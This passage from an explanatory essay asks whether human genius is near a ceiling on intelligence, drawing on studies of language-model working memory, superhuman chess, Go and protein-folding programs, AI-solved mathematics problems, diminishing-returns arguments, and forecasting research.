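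Gurnee and colleagues measured how much the model's workspace holds, and the count depends on what counts as one item. About 25 word patterns were active at a time, far more than the four chunks a person can hold. But many of these patterns belonged to a single idea. For example, after the model read only the word "shark", the patterns for "whale", "fish" and "ocean" were also active.

The researchers therefore gave the model lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those it had read so far were present at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. Older words dropped out as the model read new ones. When all the words were animals, nearly the whole list was present after the model had read the first few, including animals it had not read yet. The model seems to have represented the category as a whole, much as a person might treat it as one chunk. In another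 experiment, the model could think about two concepts at once, but had trouble doing multi-step arithmetic while keeping a concept in mind.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who both helped develop the workspace theory of the brain, compare these figures with the three or four items in human working memory. They suggest that the active words may form a single "state of mind" rather than dozens of separate contents, and think it is still unclear whether the model's limits are like human ones. The list experiment can't settle that, because the model only had to read the words. It could look back at any of them through attention, so it had little need to keep old ones active. Measuring the workspace's maximum capacity would require a problem that involves more and more unrelated ideas at once. The method also identifies only concepts named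 by a single token, and can't show how the model connects them.

A defender of the ceiling claim could argue from this finding that perhaps every general reasoner needs a narrow workspace, since brains and language models are built very differently and yet both seem to reason through one. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the workspace is a solution that learning systems "converge on". But Claude is not an independent case, since it learned from text by people, who tend to write about a few ideas at a time because that is what they and their readers can manage. And even if every reasoner needs a workspace, two narrow ones don't show that a wider one would work worse. Claude already avoids one human restriction, since it has a fresh workspace at every token and can look back at what the earlier ones contained.

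### What the models suggest about the human limit

Gong's models confuse nearby letters as people do, so such errors can occur without a biological cause. The working-memory limit in people may still be biological, because two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons.

The design explanation fits the *n*-back results better. Musslick and Cohen's trade-off predicts interference in a system that shares codes between tasks, but not in one that has learned a single task. The models trained on all kinds of text showed interference, while the tiny networks trained only on *n*-back did not. A more convincing test would be to train a general model on *n*-back until it stopped making mistakes, then check whether it had become worse at anything else. If it had not, the trade-off could hardly explain its earlier mistakes.

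The fourth premise is only that other minds *need not* share the human limit, so finding a similar limit in present models doesn't refute it. The problem also isn't confined to one design, since Gong found that another type of network, without this kind of attention, got worse as *n* increased too. But the success of the two-layer networks shows that interference on a particular task can disappear without the network getting larger.

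The limit on relating many things at once may be harder to fix. Today's models score earlier tokens one at a time, so they can search for a 63 but not for a 41 and a 22 together. A model could be built to score tokens in pairs, but a window of a million tokens contains about 500 billion pairs and more than 160 quadrillion groups of three. As the groups got larger, checking every one would become impractical for any machine. A better design would have to find the few groups that matter without trying them all, as linear algebra does with the light switches.

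## How far machines have passed the best humans, and where returns diminish

Language models may have their own working-memory limit, but machines already do some kinds of thinking better than any person. Their performance tests the ceiling claim directly, whether or not the argument from working memory is right. If the smartest people were near the ceiling, no machine should be far ahead of them. If a machine is far ahead, a defender of the claim can deny that its lead comes from greater intelligence, or argue that extra intelligence soon stops being useful.

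### Google DeepMind's assumption

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from AI. The plan assumes that there is "no human ceiling", meaning that AI will keep improving at a task after it has matched the most capable person. They support this with three claims:

- **Machines have already surpassed people at several tasks.** The examples include chess, where Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the board games Go and shogi, and predicting the shapes of proteins.
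- **AI systems are becoming more general.** Deep Blue could only play chess. OpenAI's o1, a single model from 2024, reached the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and ranked among the top 500 American students in a qualifying exam for the mathematics olympiad. Shah and colleagues therefore expect machines to surpass people at more and more tasks.
- **Nobody has given a principled reason for AI to stop at the human level.** Programs that surpass people often work very differently from people, and more computing power has so far gone with better performance.

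The third claim matters most and has the least support. Shah and colleagues call their evidence "somewhat anecdotal" because it consists of having looked for a good opposing argument and not found one. Chollet's argument that intelligence is a ratio with a best possible value may be one, though he hasn't measured how close people are to that value.

The assumption is also easier to defend than a flat denial of the ceiling claim, because it concerns one task at a time and only has to be a serious possibility to justify planning for it. DeepMind would waste some effort if it prepared for machines that surpass people and none arrived, but if it prepared only for human-level machines, its staff might have to check work they couldn't follow. Its plan therefore uses AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems.

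### Chess and Go

Chess gives the clearest measurement of the gap between machines and the best humans, because people and programs both have Elo ratings. The strongest program was rated 3643 in 2024. The highest rating any person has reached is 2882, by Magnus Carlsen in 2014. Shah and colleagues calculate that this gap gives the program an expected score of 98.8%. In a hundred games, Carlsen at his best would get about one point, perhaps from two draws.

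The gap between the best chess programs and the best human player is large, but its exact size is uncertain because programs get their ratings by playing one another, and their scale may not match the human one. Chess has a ceiling, and the best possible player would be at least as far ahead of the best human as the programs are. The leading programs may be close to that ceiling, since they draw so often against each other that organisers of computer tournaments make them start from unbalanced positions.

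In Go, the weaker player can begin with extra stones on the board. In January 2018 Ke Jie, one of the strongest players in the world, lost to Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, despite a two-stone head start. But humans can still beat strong Go programs by exploiting specific weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to find weaknesses in a leading Go program, which turned out to often fail to detect that an opponent was slowly surrounding a large group of its stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, learned to exploit this weakness and won 14 of 15 games.

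Much of the machines' lead comes from searching many possible continuations. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, rated DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 when it could search ahead and at 3,055 when it had to choose a move at once. The lower rating is slightly below that of the program that had beaten the European champion in 2015, so AlphaGo Zero without search played roughly as well as a professional with time to think. A person could in principle do the same search by hand, given an enormous amount of time, so this is a lead in speed, which the ceiling claim allows.

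A better test is whether the programs have ideas that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such ideas in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that were more typical of its games than of human games and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples.

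Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that depended on these ideas. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new positions of the same kind, and all four did better. So AlphaZero had ideas beyond the best human play, and people could learn at least some of them. The study had only four participants and no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from practice. It also can't show whether AlphaZero has ideas that people could never learn, because the researchers had excluded the ones that were hard to teach.

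### Proteins

AlphaFold can usually predict the shape a protein folds into from the list of amino acids that make it up. No biologist can do this by reading the list, and Shah and colleagues credit AlphaFold with "an intuitive understanding of proteins that far exceeds that of any human".

The program's main clue comes from evolution. If two units touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so units that change together across species are probably neighbours. Biologists already knew this and had written less successful programs that used it.

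AlphaFold 2, which made the breakthrough in 2020, keeps a record for every pair of units and repeatedly revises it by considering each possible third unit. The distances between the three units must form a triangle, so if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A and C cannot be far apart. A chain of 300 units has 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million groups of three.

A person could easily check one such triangle, but nobody could revise millions of them together until they all fit, using numbers learned from known structures. AlphaFold's success therefore seems to come mostly from data and computation, and only partly, if at all, from relating more things in a single step. We can't fully separate these explanations, because no biologist knows how to interpret the long lists of numbers that make up the program's records. Still, AlphaFold's success is only weak evidence for the working-memory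 argument, which implies that a mind able to relate more things at once would understand more. AlphaFold also only predicts the structures of molecules, so we can infer little from it about general intelligence.

### Open problems in mathematics

General models are harder to dismiss because one model can work on many kinds of problems. Smith writes in Noahpinion that people still do better at some mental tasks, but these advantages tend to disappear almost as quickly as anyone can identify them.

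AI has also solved problems that nobody had solved before. Nautilus reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as the primes. The main idea came from the AI, and leading mathematicians checked the result.

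A bigger result, which Noahpinion reports, is that an AI model has disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had worked on for 87 years. The conjecture concerns formulas that turn some numbers into others using only addition and multiplication. One such formula turns the pair (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + *y*², *y*). Subtracting the square of the second number from the first reverses it. A standard calculation with derivatives, called the Jacobian determinant, gives 1 for this formula. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is a fixed number other than zero, a formula of the same kind reverses the original.

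One counterexample is enough to disprove this claim. Checking it takes only algebra, however hard it was for a machine to find. Understanding why it works may be harder, since Smith adds that Terence Tao used AI to help him understand the solution.

He also reports that AI answered an important open question in quantum cryptography at about the same time, and that Erdős's problems are now almost easy for the best models.

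### What a perfect score can't measure

Isaac Newton and a bright ten-year-old would both get full marks on a times tables test, so the test wouldn't show any difference between them. Any test with a top score of 100% has this problem once someone gets close to the top.

Chollet's ARC puzzles can't show how far a machine has passed people, because he designed them to be easy for people. A machine that solves all of them has caught up with people on that test, and might be slightly or enormously better. A set of very hard problems from many areas of mathematics would show a little more, because probably no one person could solve them all. A machine that did would be ahead of any individual mathematician, but not necessarily ahead of mathematicians as a group, since the people who set the problems would know the answers.

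To measure how far machines have passed people, researchers need a scale that extends beyond human performance. Chess ratings provide one, because a stronger player can always win more often. Unsolved problems are a rougher measure. Solving one exceeds what anyone had done, but the problem may have stayed open because few people had tried it. That is probably true of some of Erdős's problems, because he left so many.

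Hector Zenil of King's College London has designed a test that uses compression, not human performance, as its standard. The sequence 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 can be shortened to "the square numbers", while a random sequence has no description shorter than itself. An ideal system would find a shorter description whenever one exists. In Nautilus, Zenil calls compression "basically the history of science", because astronomers, for instance, replaced long tables of the planets' positions with a few laws.

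Zenil's team found that some newer language models did worse on this test than older ones. He thinks developers have tuned their models to do well on tests of human-like ability and neglected deeper kinds of intelligence. If so, rising scores on familiar tests overstate how much cleverer the models have become. But it is odd for scores on an intelligence test to fall while models are solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The test may leave out much of what makes a model good at mathematics, or machines may get better at one kind of thinking and worse at another.

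### Surpassing people without leaving them behind

Suppose a machine proves a theorem in 100,000 lines, each of which a student could check. No person would have found the proof, but a person could understand every step. The machine may have needed only to work faster and longer than people can. Beating people, even at a thousand tasks, therefore doesn't show that a machine thinks in ways they could never follow.

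Shah and colleagues similarly say in a footnote that machines with only human abilities could produce results "qualitatively beyond what humans accomplish" if they ran in much greater numbers and at much higher speed. This is a reason to take such machines seriously, but it also makes quality superintelligence hard to detect, because it is hard to tell from the results alone whether they came from a better mind or from a million ordinary ones working very fast.

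Stronger evidence would be an idea that a machine uses reliably but the best human experts cannot grasp, even with years of study and the machine's help. Nobody has a clear case. AlphaFold comes closest, since biologists can't explain in detail why it predicts one shape and not another, but that may be because its records are disorganized rather than because they contain a deep idea. The grandmasters' progress suggests that experts can learn a machine's ideas, at least the ones the grandmasters were shown. Even if someone found a clear case, a supporter of the universality thesis could always reply that the experts needed more time.

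The results do show, more narrowly, that the best unaided people are well below what is possible in chess and in predicting protein structure, and probably now in much of mathematics. A defender of the ceiling claim has to say that these tasks are special, or that they measure something other than intelligence.

### Why weather forecasts run out

The strongest remaining argument for a ceiling is that machines could become much more intelligent than people, but that this would make little practical difference because the benefits of intelligence level off in most of life. On this view, mathematics and chess would be exceptions, since everything a mathematician or player needs to know is in the axioms or on the board.

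In weather forecasting, the limit comes from small errors in the measurements. If the error doubles every *d* days, a starting error *e* reaches some larger size *E* after

$$t = d \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{E}{e}\right)$$

days. Suppose that the error doubles every two days, which is roughly right for large weather systems, and that a temperature forecast becomes useless once it is 8 degrees out.

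| Starting error | Useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 1 degree | 6 days |
| 0.5 degrees | 8 days |
| 0.25 degrees | 10 days |
| 0.03 degrees | 16 days |
| 0.00024 degrees | 30 days |

Each doubling of measurement accuracy extends the weather forecast by two days. Going from 8 days to 16 requires measurements 16 times as accurate, and going from 8 to 30 requires measurements about 2,000 times as accurate. These requirements are the same however intelligent the forecaster is, because the missing information is in the atmosphere and can't be worked out by thinking.

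The real position is worse, because errors in small features, such as a single storm cloud, double much faster than errors in large ones and then spread to them. Each improvement in the measurements therefore extends the forecast by less than the last. Edward Lorenz, the American meteorologist who founded the study of chaos, argued in 1969 that the range might be limited however small the starting error. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks.

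Forecasters have nevertheless improved enormously, because they did not start near the limit. Sotala points out that weather forecasting once relied mostly on guesswork and intuition, since forecasters knew of almost no reliable signs. Modern theory gave them some. How predictable a subject is depends partly on the predictor, so a better reasoner might be able to predict what looks hopeless to people today. Even recently, forecasts could still be improved using the same observations. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Skillful Medium-Range Global Weather Forecasting*, trained a neural network on past weather, and it beat the leading conventional system on 90% of their measures.

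### Returns that shrink

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Walsh (2016) makes a more general argument against the idea that machines will improve themselves in a runaway process. He still expected machines to become more intelligent than people within 30 or 40 years, but several of his arguments would also imply limits on what greater intelligence could achieve.

One is that improvements may get smaller. Suppose a machine starts at the human level, which we can call 1, and its first redesign adds a half. If each further redesign adds half as much as the one before, its intelligence will be

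$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots = 2$$

at most. The machine can improve for ever without getting beyond twice the human level. Walsh adds that the problems may get harder as the machines get better. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, called this the "complexity brake": the more scientists learn about something like the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to make further progress.

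Another argument comes from the theory of computation. If the only way to solve a puzzle with on-off switches is to try every setting, each extra switch doubles the work. A computer a million times as fast could handle only 20 more switches in the same time. A cleverer method can often avoid this search, as linear algebra does with the building's lamp. But Walsh points out that some problems will remain hard for any mind, however clever its methods, even if it accepts approximate answers.

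Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies to each of Walsh's arguments, after admitting that he had made nearly all of them himself a year earlier. On shrinking improvements, he points out that they can still add up without limit. The sum

$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 + \dots$$

eventually passes any number, although each term is smaller than the one before.

This is correct, but it helps Yampolskiy less than it seems to, because the sum grows more and more slowly. It passes 3 after 11 terms and 5 after 83, but it takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and more than 270 million to pass 20. A machine that improved in this way would have no ceiling, but it would soon look as if it had one. Yampolskiy's better answer is that a more intelligent machine may also be better at finding improvements, in which case they need not shrink. Neither series is based on data, so the exchange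 shows only that diminishing returns may or may not lead to a ceiling.

Yampolskiy replies that physical limits may be too far away to matter. He seems to be right about computing power. Shah and colleagues cite a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that computers could keep doubling in power every 18 months until about 2250, some 150 more doublings, before reaching physical limits. But the benefits of more computing power can diminish long before then, as they would in weather forecasting.

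Walsh sees no reason to think that human intelligence is near any limit, or that the limits are far above us, so his argument does little to support the claim that intelligence has a ceiling near human genius.

### The debate of 2026

Noahpinion describes how the question came up again once AI had clearly passed people at many tasks but daily life had hardly changed. Most people used AI every day, yet they kept their jobs, and productivity grew at a decent but unremarkable rate. It quotes Clifford Sosin, who suggested talking for an hour to Fable 5, an Anthropic model, and then to your ten smartest friends. He thought the model would seem smarter than any of them, but said superintelligence had turned out to be "kind of incremental".

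Sosin's explanation is that people have only a few, scattered facts about the world and use reasoning to fill the gaps between them. In mathematics, programming and office work, the gaps are easy to fill and answers are easy to check, so a better reasoner does extremely well. Most things that matter are less orderly, and to understand them a better reasoner needs more facts, which can come only from contact with the world.

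The AI researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think many tasks have a high *irreducible error*, meaning a rate of mistakes that nobody could avoid because the events are partly random, and that people are already close to this limit. They predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, particularly people working in teams with simple tools.

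A third writer, Ruxandra Teslo, blames governance and other friction for the slow change. If she is right, the benefits of intelligence are large but delayed. An unchanged economy fits her view as well as Sosin's, so it is poor evidence that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. Machines that could prove new theorems had also existed for only a few months.

Smith takes the possibility seriously but doesn't think it would make AI unimportant. The number of human minds depends on how many children people have, while a company can run more AI agents by building more data centres. A million good scientists who cost little to run would matter a great deal even if none was better than the best human.

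Sosin's point about facts seems right, but it is less of a limit than he suggests, because better reasoners also collect better facts. Somebody who knows which experiment to do may learn in an afternoon what a less able colleague would learn in a year. Choosing better experiments doesn't help with events that happen only once, like an election, and for those the argument depends on how much of the error is irreducible.

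### Forecasters who kept improving

Irreducible error is possible to calculate if one knows the true probabilities. On the scale that Tetlock used for his forecasters, 0 is perfect and guessing gets 0.5. Suppose an event really has a 70% chance of happening. The best forecast is 70%, and somebody who gives it can expect a score of

$$0.7 \times 2 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 2 \times 0.7^2 = 0.42$$

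An infinitely intelligent forecaster couldn't expect to do better than this, which is only slightly better than guessing. If most political questions were like this, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right that more intelligence would improve forecasts only a little.

In the first year of Tetlock's forecasting project, the superforecasters scored 0.25 and the other participants 0.37, where lower is better. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had reached 0.07, which is about what the best possible forecaster would expect if every event were 96% certain one way or the other. So much of what looked like chance to the ordinary participants was really a lack of skill or effort.

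The questions changed from year to year, so the fall from 0.25 to 0.07 may be partly due to easier questions in the second year. Forecasters could also update their answers as the deadline approached, when outcomes are much easier to predict.

Forecasting matters here because experts in fields that depend on it often stop improving early. Sotala cites a list by the psychologist James Shanteau in which weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants perform well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts perform badly. In some fields, experienced people are hardly better than beginners. Sotala attributes this to how rarely they find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster learns the next day, but an analyst who predicts unrest in some country may wait years for an unclear answer.

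The superforecasters' results suggest that the experts had levelled off well short of the limit. An outsider could easily mistake the experts' plateau for a ceiling, because they have years of practice and no longer improve. The superforecasters mostly had no special knowledge of the subjects, but they received scores on their forecasts. A newspaper column reported that they did about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read secret material. That figure comes from an unnamed participant in the project, and the American intelligence agencies have neither confirmed nor denied it, so the case shouldn't rest on it.

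Some details of how the superforecasters worked also suggest that forecasts could still improve. They distinguished between a 3% chance and a 4% chance, and their forecasts became less accurate when researchers rounded them to the nearest 5%. Forecasters in teams scored better than equally trained people working alone, by 0.05 to 0.10 in the first year and 0.02 to 0.08 in the second. Sotala thinks a machine could do better than a team, because team members lose time reading the same material and writing to each other. But the smaller gain in the second year would also be expected if the forecasters were getting closer to the limit.

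Sotala also cites evidence from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed more than 5,000 exceptionally able Americans for decades. Even within the top 1%, those who scored higher as children went on to achieve more.

| Group | Doctorate | Tenure at a top-50 US university | Patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 1% | | 1% |
| Lowest quarter of the top 1% | 20% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
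| Highest quarter of the top 1% | 32% | 3% | 7.5% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | | | 19% |

The last three rows differ noticeably, so the returns to extra intelligence had not levelled off within the human range. Tenure is a weaker measure than patents, because universities have a fixed number of posts and a tiny advantage can decide who gets one. Abler children may also have had better schools or more ambition, which could partly explain the differences. The table ends at the level of ability found in about one person in 10,000, so it can't show what happens above the ablest people.

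Some events will remain unpredictable. The superforecasters showed no ability to predict shocks such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. But Tetlock and his co-author Dan Gardner argue that the consequences of a shock are often much easier to predict, such as whether the United States would threaten the Taliban if they didn't hand over Osama bin Laden, and whether the Taliban would give in. A machine that couldn't foresee the attacks might still have predicted their consequences better than any government.
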